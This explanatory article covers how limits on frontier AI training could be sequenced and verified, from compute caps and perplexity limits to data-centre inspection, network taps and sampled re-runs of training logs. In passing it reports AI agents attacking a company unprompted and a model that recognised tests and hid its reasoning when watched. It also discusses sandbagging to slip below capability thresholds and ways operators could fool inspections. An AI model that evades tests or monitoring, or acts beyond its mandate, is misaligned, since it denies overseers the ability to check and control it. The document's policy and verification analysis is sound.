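# Sequencing verified limits on frontier AI training against other commitments

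## Training runs, rival developers and the question of what comes first

A training limit is any rule that caps, delays or forbids the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models beyond a stated threshold, which may be an amount of computation, a level of ability or a date. No treaty imposes such a limit, but during 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies began to argue that the most advanced development should slow, and some of them proposed limits of their own. They have not settled whether to start with the limit, the means of checking it, or a series of small trades that builds up both. The order matters because a company that restrains itself first may fall behind its rivals, but if it waits for proof of their restraint, the danger it fears may arrive before the proof does.

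### Training runs and how to measure them

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software compares the prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats over trillions of fragments. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) describes pre-training as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. Later stages train the model to follow instructions, use tools or work through long problems. A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached.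 Most proposals for a limit are aimed at these developers' largest runs.

Anyone who knows the hardware can estimate how much calculation a training run involves. Engineers call this amount compute and count it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run in seconds. As an illustration, if 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 operations per second, and a run achieves 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), it uses about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same work would take 1,000 such chips 10,000 days, or more than 27 years.

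This trade-off between chips and time makes the largest runs hard to conceal. Members of an interdisciplinary research group argue in *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Mint, that training a model significantly beyond the current frontier would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They concede that someone training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. The writers favour a global pause, and their case depends on the claim about large runs, but the arithmetic supports that claim as long as training methods do not become drastically more efficient.

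That proviso matters because compute measures the effort put into a model, not the model's ability. As methods improve, developers get more from the same number of operations, so a fixed FLOP limit permits more capable models each year. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, instead propose using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder for outsiders to observe because they need access to the model to test it, whereas a hundred thousand chips need a building and a power supply that outsiders can see.

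### What a developer risks by slowing alone

Most frontier AI companies are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Chinese developers are close behind, and the US and Chinese governments both have a stake in who leads. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

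This estimate comes from one competitor, but Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, also regards the US lead over China as short, though he wants far more restraint than Amodei does. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the US lead is "nowhere near that long".

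A developer with a three-month lead loses half of it by pausing for six weeks while its pursuer continues at the same speed, and all of it by pausing for three months. The blog Continuations argues that no laboratory can slow down alone without losing its position, though all of them would be better off if they slowed down together. A company that falls behind can lose customers and investors, but Amodei's larger fear is that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful systems first.

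Some commentators doubt that slowing down would be so damaging. Continuations argues that businesses are years away from absorbing what current models can already do, so the returns to racing are shrinking. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, believes the American lead over China is larger than Amodei allows and that the danger of losing it is manageable. The argument about slow adoption, however, considers a model's value to customers but leaves out its value in building the next model, which increasingly concerns developers. If AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same (recursive self-improvement), a lead of a few months could widen, and sales figures would be a poor guide to its value.

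### A pause, pacing, verification and a promise nobody can check

Public discussion often runs these four together, and the confusion has consequences, since a person may reasonably support one and oppose another.

A pause is a training limit that temporarily stops all runs above a set threshold but does not switch off existing models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called for a pause in 2023. It said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* that it was not seeking a ban on all AI research and development, or on systems already on the market.

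Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should take adequate time to align their models (make them pursue what their developers intend) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators should confirm this. He said explicitly that he did not mean halting model training or technical progress. Altman took the same view, writing that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

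Headlines blur the distinction between a narrow limit and a full pause. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) calls this a "60- to 90-day pause", but a developer could keep training throughout and would stop only that one use of that one model. Similarly, when Anthropic postponed a pre-training run by at least six weeks, some readers took it for a full pause, although smaller-scale research continued inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

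Verification means having an outsider check whether a party keeps its commitment. It does not slow training by itself, since an inspector can watch a company train as fast as it likes. Amodei favours embedded evaluators, outside examiners with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer, and compares their role to that of the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. How much these evaluators can verify depends on who sets the terms. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told the Associated Press that such auditing remains "company-controlled" until companies make their commitments firm and public.

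That leaves the promise nobody can check, where a rival cannot know whether the company is doing what it promised, even if it is. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the newsletter TechTrenches, makes this complaint about Anthropic's postponed run, noting that no outsider saw the original start date and none will see the day training begins. Its writer still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had also reported a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus offers real but indirect assurance that helps an investor judge whether a delay took place, but it does not help a competitor who needs to know, week by week, whether the chips are idle.

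### From the 2023 letter to the proposals of late 2026

Calls for a pause predate the argument about sequence. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. OpenAI had written that at some point the most advanced efforts might need to agree to limit the growth of the compute they used for new models, and the letter said that point had come.

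No developer adopted the pause. The signatories wanted laboratories to stop immediately and verifiably, but they did not explain how anyone would verify the stop. A system of inspection takes time to build, so the two demands could not take effect together, and the letter did not say which should take priority. The institute took some comfort from the fact that its call addressed "a very small pool of actors". A small pool makes agreement easier, but a pause that must include every key actor still fails if one of them declines.

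Amodei objected to the 2023 proposal for a different reason. In September 2026 he wrote that slowing down had made little sense at the time because nobody could have said what to do with the extra months. Models were too weak to deceive, manipulate or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way, and he compared studying them for those dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Two developments had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. His reasoning justifies slowing now but doesn't settle who should slow first.

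Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on one Saturday in September. By the end of November the proposals had become more specific. Amodei published an essay setting out principles for federal legislation, including risk assessments, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he disclosed the company's training delay in the same essay. Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how much more intelligent AI systems may be than people. They complained that OpenAI was making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards, and said that its own pause in September had put it at a real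 competitive disadvantage.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful laboratories in one country would set the limits for everybody.

Governments have gone less far than the companies. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected them to exchange practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping called for coordination against AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*,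 2026). Donald Trump told the regional summit there that his country opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). None of these steps limits training. Britain, which hosts the G20 summit in 2027, wants an agreement there whose principles include independent verification of AI development (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

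### Three orders, with two developers

Suppose A and B are frontier developers of nearly equal strength. Each would stop training above some threshold if the other did too, but neither can see what the other is doing in its data centres.

Under limit first, A stops before B has promised anything and before anyone can inspect B. A hopes that its example, public pressure or B's own fear of the technology will persuade B to stop too. If B does, they save the time negotiation would have taken. If B carries on, A loses its position and must decide whether to start again. Lifland recommends this order for countries. He argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. He would have the United States resume only if negotiation failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to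 race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

Under verification first, A and B continue training while they build the means of inspection. They might register their chips, admit inspectors and agree on what counts as a breach. Both stop once each can see what the other is doing. Neither has to trust the other, which is the main advantage of this order. But if inspection takes two years to build, both developers may train past the limit they meant to observe. A conditional pledge, such as the one Anthropic made in June 2026 to slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same, follows this order because it has no effect until somebody can check the rivals.

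Under a staged exchange, A and B trade small steps and check each one before taking the next. For example, each reports how many chips it owns. After inspectors confirm both reports, A postpones one training run by a month and B does the same. If B then cheats, A has lost only a month. But a long series of small steps may never add up to a limit that matters, and either side can stop once it has the easy gains.

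Amodei's ideas for international agreement could serve as steps in such a sequence. They start with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, followed by testing before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a full pause, which he considers the hardest to achieve. He ranked them by difficulty but did not make each step depend on proof that the parties had complied with the previous one.

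The orders can also be mixed. A might admit examiners even though B does not, and continue training at full speed. A then gives up some secrecy instead of its lead. Anthropic made a move of this kind when it committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. But thezvi reports that neither company has given its evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

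## What a limit on training restricts and how long it holds

Developers A and B could agree on any of the three orders and still disagree about what they had promised to stop. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work, and warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone develops a better one first. By the end of November 2026, several versions had been proposed. They differ in what an outsider would have to observe and in how well they would keep working as training methods improve.

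### A cap on compute

The simplest candidate caps the compute in a single training run:

FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

At 40 per cent utilisation (the achieved share of peak speed), the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier illustration performs about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. It would reach a limit of 10^26 FLOP per training run after 29 days, while a cluster of 10,000 such chips would take about 290 days.

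An inspector can use the formula to calculate the shortest time a forbidden run would take. If she assumes 100 per cent utilisation, she does not have to rely on the operator's figures. Even at that rate, ten thousand chips working alone need about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so they could not start and finish a forbidden run between two quarterly visits. She has to count the chips and know their type, but she does not have to read code or test models.

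This convenience explains much of the cap's appeal, and its defenders have rarely claimed more for it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) used pre-training compute as a proxy for risk. They suggested that an ideal agreement might instead rest on an approved safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, but thought AI safety was too poorly understood for that to work. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) defended thresholds as a first filter for choosing which models regulators should test, and called it foolish to use them alone to decide whether a company may release a model. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) floated a limit on how fast frontier capability may grow each year, but suggested tracking compute and energy to help make oversight practical.

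### How better methods weaken a fixed cap

The gap between the two widens over time as developers clean their data better, redesign their networks and find ways to adjust the weights with less compute. Published estimates of the combined efficiency gain vary, but threefold a year is a reasonable low case and sixfold a reasonable high case. The table applies both rates to a cap of 10^26 FLOP.

| After two years | Gain of 3x a year | Gain of 6x a year |
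|---|---|---|
| What a run of 10^26 FLOP achieves, in today's FLOP | 9 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| Cap that would hold capability at today's level | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Time 5,000 chips need to reach that lower cap | 64 days | 16 days |

Even if nobody amends the rule, the effective cap rises ninefold in the low case and 36-fold in the high one. A regulator can lower the cap to compensate, but much smaller sites then become relevant. Five thousand chips are a minor worry on their own today because they need about 580 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, but they would matter much more if they needed only 16 days, as in the high case. Scher and Thiergart add that developers are learning to spread one run over many sites, so inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

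The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long a cap holds. If developers plan runs of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the law caps them at 10^26, better methods make up the missing factor of three in a year at the low rate and in a little over seven months at the high one. After that, a developer can legally train the model that the cap prevented. The cap still slows progress, because without it the developer would have had both better methods and more compute.

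Some evidence suggests the rate is rising. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent almost three months inside Anthropic and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before. According to TechTrenches, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. The finding concerns capability at one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. But a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, believes that gains in compute efficiency make up a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If that is right, the 6x case may be too cautious.

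### What a pre-training cap leaves out

A limit on pre-training, even one lowered on schedule, covers only part of how models improve. It leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever led to success. It also leaves out the compute used when people use the model, which a developer can increase by letting the model reason at length before it answers.

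OpenAI's record suggests that a limit on pre-training would not have restricted most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025. OpenAI has published a measure of how strong its models were after pre-training alone, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. Pre-training has since begun to improve quickly again, so leaving out later training may matter less now. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter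 systems despite the limit.

Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and gains some of its ability without repeating the original training run. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. It counts distillation as only one of the channels for following, along with copying proven efficiency gains and stealing secrets. A follower could stay under a FLOP cap and still gain ability through distillation, though it would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down.

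One answer is to count all of a company's compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log every job on its chips, including who ran it, how long it took, and which model or data it used. Staff and software would sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. A regulator could then limit the share of compute used to improve capabilities. In their illustration, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, and most of the freed compute goes to serving customers. In a post of the same title on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 per cent limit from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

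This limit covers reinforcement learning and in-house data generation, but the auditor has to judge what each job is for. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities work precisely. They also argue that their basic method would fail under the pressure of a real slowdown, although further measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. A fixed share, such as 20 per cent of a company's chips, also amounts to more compute whenever the company buys more chips.

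### Perplexity as a common measure

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would limit the result of pre-training instead of the effort that goes into it. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes perplexity as a measure that all developers could share.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity summarises the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next. Suppose a passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse, 4. A uniform choice among four tokens has the same perplexity. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity. The natural logarithm is about 1.39 for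 the first model and 0.69 for the second.

On OpenAI's main test set, taken from its internal codebase, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2, if these are natural logarithms), but does not claim to know what they will be.

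He wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. As Business Standard reported, he did not specify the first limit or say when it might take effect.

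Efficiency gains weaken a FLOP cap but not a perplexity limit. A developer that doubles its efficiency reaches the perplexity limit sooner but still has to stop there. Its further improvements accumulate. After two years at 3x a year, a developer at the limit would have methods equivalent to a ninefold increase in compute, ready to use as soon as the limit ends or is evaded. Larsen and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on training algorithms too. They still favour the limit without that restriction, because the build-up does net harm only if the harm from the later surge outweighs the benefit of the delay.

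Checking a reported score is harder than reading it. Scores depend on the test text and on how a developer cuts text into tokens. Microsoft could report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it used OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test, and they worry more about cheating. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that occur in the test text. An auditor would notice that trick but would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones, and might also have to train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

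It is also unclear how closely the score tracks danger. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove accuracy. Thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but doubts that it shows cause and effect, since everything else about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki concedes that long reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity. He also expects small improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence near the unknown floor, where no model can predict the remaining text. A limit set slightly too low could then allow a large increase in intelligence.

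### Tiers and capability thresholds

Altman and Brockman include perplexity in a wider scheme to limit how far AI can get ahead of people. In their statement for OpenAI, they justify the limit by arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI may escape control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Within it, developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, and the first test would be whether people can monitor the model.

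The statement says that interpreting such standards will take some judgement, but not who would exercise it. UA.News notes that the statement gives government no role and sets no consequences for a company that breaks the rules. An outsider would have to check a perplexity score, other evaluations, the quality of the safeguards, and an as yet undefined comparison with human ability.

Amodei also prefers thresholds. According to UA.News, he considered a legal limit on the compute companies devote to capabilities but favoured a rule forbidding them to train or deploy models beyond a given capability level without matching safeguards. A regulator would set the levels. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further with a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported.

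Capability thresholds come closest to limiting what people fear, such as a model that can help build a biological weapon or automate AI research. If the tests are good, developers can't get around these thresholds with reinforcement learning or distillation. But models can sometimes recognise the tests, which makes the results less reliable. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, recounts that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test ends. It may also underperform, so that it appears to be below a threshold it has already crossed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests training the model on the tested tasks to expose deliberate underperformance, which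 requires far more access to the model than questioning it does.

The same paper also proposes limiting risk directly, in addition to capability. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's existential risk, the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the law would cap it at perhaps 1 per cent a month. The proposal rewards safer designs as well as slower ones. However, it depends on forecasts that nobody can check against experience, and the paper acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for lower numbers.

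### Waiting periods

Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The law Amodei proposes would set a longer waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Both versions exempt work on safety and security.

A 14-day wait before new models can work on their successors would have little effect at present. If each generation of models takes 120 days, the wait lengthens the cycle by at most 12 per cent, and probably by less, since researchers can keep using the older model. A 90-day wait would add up to 75 per cent. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, these maximums would rise to 47 and 300 per cent. However fast development became, new models could start work on their successors at most 26 times a year under the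 14-day rule and about four times under the 90-day rule. A wait therefore restricts development more as recursive self-improvement becomes faster and more dangerous, whereas a FLOP cap restricts it less, but a wait does not limit how much each model improves on the last.

To check that a company kept to a waiting period, an auditor must know what the new model worked on and why. TechTrenches complains that Amodei's essay does not say that anyone checks the 14-day wait, logs which jobs used the new model, or publishes the log. It also complains that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as capabilities work and which as exempt safety work. The job records that Dean and Larsen propose would help, because they tie each internal use of a model to the research jobs it launched. An auditor could search the records from a new model's waiting period for its name and read about the jobs that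 followed.

### Whether to start with the easiest limit

The ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence above, and the middle places are close. For ease of checking, 1 is the easiest. For risk, 1 is the limit that would address the most risk if enforced well.

| Limit | What an outsider must observe | Ease of checking | Risk addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on pre-training compute | Chip numbers and running time | 1 | 7 |
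| Perplexity limit until a monitoring milestone | Scores on a shared text, training code and data | 2 | 5 |
| Waiting period of 14 to 90 days | Each use of the new model and its purpose | 3 | 6 |
| Limit on the share of compute for capabilities | All jobs on all chips, and their purpose | 4 | 4 |
| Capability thresholds with required safeguards | Results of tests that the model may recognise | 5 | 2 |
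| Altman and Brockman's tiers | Perplexity, other tests, safeguards and a comparison with people | 6 | 3 |
| Ceiling on estimated risk | Nearly everything inside the company | 7 | 1 |

The two rankings are almost the reverse of each other. AI Futures Project would start with easy rules, including a simple temporary pause if necessary, and move to better but harder ones as the government learns to run them. It argues that the US government could impose a first limit today with little preparation, whereas a good system of risk assessment does not yet exist. If dangerous capabilities are close, a crude limit now may well be more useful than a precise one in two years.

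But ease of checking alone is a weak reason to choose a limit. A developer could make most of its progress through reinforcement learning while keeping its pre-training below 10^26 FLOP. Its rivals would then have little reason to feel safer, even though an inspector could confirm with near certainty that it had complied. By the arithmetic above, such a cap might hold back a given model for about a year, so it makes sense as a first step only if the parties agree at the outset when to lower or replace it.

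Among companies in one country, a better first step is probably a limit that rests on job records, even though it is harder to check. The records that verify a waiting period also verify a compute share, and they give auditors practice in the judgements that capability thresholds demand. Two rival states may not have that choice. If neither will let the other's inspectors read its code, chips and running time may be all that either can observe, and a compute cap becomes the first step for want of another. (Limits on chip production would avoid the need to look inside data centres, at the cost of restricting every other use of the chips.)

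A weak first limit could also take the place of a stronger one if politicians adopt it and consider the matter settled. Larsen and colleagues take this danger seriously for a perplexity limit. But they think the value of having any real standard most likely outweighs the danger, since developers could then extend the standard to other kinds of progress.

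## How a pause is checked at declared data centres

If two rival states can observe only each other's chips and how long they run, the easiest pause to verify is one in which the chips stop. The operator disconnects the site from the grid and its backup generators, and an inspector confirms that it draws no power. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that such a check could be ready in less than a year, but they saw it as a measure for emergencies and transitions, because the same chips may be producing a great deal of economic value or supporting critical services. A pause that leaves existing models running is harder to verify, because the inspector has to find out whether a large share of the active chips is training a new model.

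Training a model and running it for users (called serving, or inference) both consist of basic arithmetic, and no single instrument can reliably distinguish them. The proposals therefore combine several checks at declared sites, which are data centres that a party has reported and opened to inspection. The examples below treat the earlier cluster of 100,000 chips as one such site, under a pause that forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

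### What an inspector has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four claims to check: the operator did the work it declared, that work complied with the rules, no other large job ran on the declared chips, and nobody holds a large stock of undeclared chips. The last claim calls for different methods from the other three.

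A violator needs only one of these checks to fail and will choose the weakest. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance that the weakest check catches it, so a verifier gains little by perfecting one check while another stays weak. Baker and colleagues also restrict their analysis to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, which covers a pause on the largest runs but not small experiments.

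### Declaring and counting the chips

The operator first reports where its AI chips are, how many it has and who owns them. Inspectors then visit the site, count the chips and compare their unique identifiers with the register. They can attach seals that show whether anyone has tampered with a chip, and install cameras to watch the racks between visits. Scher and Thiergart also propose that both parties monitor the entrances so that nobody can carry chips in or out unseen. The START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed similar monitoring of the perimeters and gates of certain missile plants.

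Baker and colleagues borrow another practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities, including during construction, to make sure they have no hidden rooms. They also point out that the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, although this could have helped an enemy choose targets. Sharing a list of data centres is probably no harder.

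Counting chips is enough at a site too small to finish a forbidden training run between two visits. But 100,000 chips at full speed could finish one in under 12 days, so at a large site the inspector also needs to know whether the chips are working together.

### Links that can serve a model but not train one

To train a large model, thousands of chips each process a different batch of data, work out how the weights should change, and combine their results before starting on the next batch. These proposed changes, called gradients, are about as large as the model, so the chips need very fast links. Serving a model requires much less bandwidth between groups of chips, because a group of a few dozen to a few hundred can hold the whole model, answer its own share of users, and send out only text.

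Scher and Thiergart propose to exploit this difference by dividing a site into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything outside. Technicians would install networking equipment that enforces the limit, and inspectors and cameras would confirm that nobody had changed it. The operator would not have to show anyone its code or buy new AI chips.

Training a model across pods takes far more outside bandwidth than generating text. For example, the gradients of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes. A pod with an outside link of 1 gigabit per second would need almost four and a half hours to send them once, and a run with 100,000 such exchanges would last about 50 years. A pod that generates 100,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each, uses about 0.3 per cent of the same link. Nor could a pod train the model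 by itself, since its 128 chips at full speed would need almost 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Another advantage of this check is that it does not depend on how efficiently the operator uses its chips. Pods that cannot exchange gradients fast enough cannot take part in a large run, whatever else they are doing. Scher and Thiergart think it may be one of the most effective mechanisms available if states need verification soon.

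However, a strict limit would interfere with permitted services that send images and video, which take up far more of a link than text. Better methods of training across distant sites would also weaken the limit. If they cut the data exchanged in the example a hundredfold, the 50 years would shrink to six months. The parties would therefore have to revise the limit from time to time, as they would a compute cap. The limit probably restricts reinforcement learning less, because much of that work resembles serving a model.

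### Recording what enters and leaves

Some permitted jobs will not fit inside a pod. A weather simulation or an approved safety experiment may need fast links across much of the site, and the verifier then needs evidence of what the chips running the job did. One source is a network tap, a device that copies the data passing along a connection.

Baker and colleagues explain that the best place for a tap is between individual chips, but these connections are also the hardest to reach. They carry terabytes per second and are often proprietary or packaged with the chip, so engineers would have to redesign the hardware to insert a tap. Connections between servers carry closer to 100 gigabytes per second and are easier to tap, but they reveal less about the work. Even at this slower rate, the data would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so a tap has to keep only a random sample or process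 the data as it passes.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would hash and time-stamp all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a piece of data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash alone. If the verifier later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared jobs matched the recorded hashes. A secret job would need code and data from outside, and its results would be of little use until they left the data centre. The proposal does not try to establish whether a declared job was allowed or whether the operator has chips elsewhere.

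The operator may worry that the tap is a spying device. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya suggests making taps simple enough to inspect physically and leaving the complicated analysis to a separate cluster. A splitter on the tap's optical cable would also give the operator a copy of every bit sent to the verifier.

### Logs and random re-runs

The verifier needs a record of the work to compare these hashes with, so the operator keeps a log of each job, including its code, data and settings, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). This approach comes partly from Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring compute, in which chips would securely record certain values as they trained a model, the operator would keep a transcript detailed enough to repeat the run, and a verifier would repeat parts of it. Jia and colleagues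 had already suggested in 2021 that someone could show that they had trained a model by letting others reproduce segments of the training.

The operator first gives the verifier a hash of every log entry, which commits the operator to the contents without revealing them. The verifier then chooses entries at random. If the operator changed an entry after learning it had been chosen, the hash would no longer match. For each chosen entry, trusted hardware starts from the recorded checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next checkpoint and compares the weights. For a model in service, it repeats a sample of the answers.

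The chance that the sample includes at least one false entry is:

detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Here f is the share of entries that are false and n is the number the verifier re-runs. One random choice misses the false entries with probability 1 − f, so all n choices miss them with probability (1 − f)^n. If 1 per cent of entries are false and the verifier re-runs 300, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the chance of detection is about 95 per cent.

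The number of samples does not depend on the size of the site. In 90 days, the 100,000 chips provide 216 million chip-hours. If each log entry covers 1,000 chip-hours, the 300 samples cover 300,000, or 0.14 per cent of the total. A trusted cluster of 500 similar chips could rerun the sampled work in 25 days.

But the formula rests on several assumptions:

- The verifier chooses at random, and the operator can neither predict the choice nor change the entries afterwards.
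- Each entry covers the same amount of compute. Otherwise 1 per cent of the entries could represent much more than 1 per cent of the work.
- A re-run always exposes a false entry. If it did so only half the time, detection would fall to 78 per cent, and the verifier would need about 600 samples to get back to 95.
- Honest entries always match. If 1 per cent of them failed for innocent reasons, an entirely honest operator would still produce about three mismatches in every 300 samples.
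- The log is complete. Sampling cannot test work that nobody wrote down.

AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so a rerun may not exactly match an honest record. The verifier has to eliminate this variation or allow for it. Choi and colleagues, who developed tests for training transcripts in 2023, found in some experiments that the variation was small compared with the signs of a false record. When a result remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier escalate gradually, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, if necessary, a temporary halt to the cluster.

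A successful re-run shows that the declared work leads to the declared result, but the chips might have obtained that result in some other way. The operator must therefore show that nobody could have produced the record without doing the work. To address this, Choi and colleagues require the initial weights and the order of the training data to be verifiably random, which rules out many forged histories. They also test whether each checkpoint fits the data the model had just processed, since models tend to remember recent data best. Baker and colleagues regard these as powerful defences but note that they have had only limited testing and cannot exclude new forms of deception. The random-order test also does not work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in much reinforcement learning.

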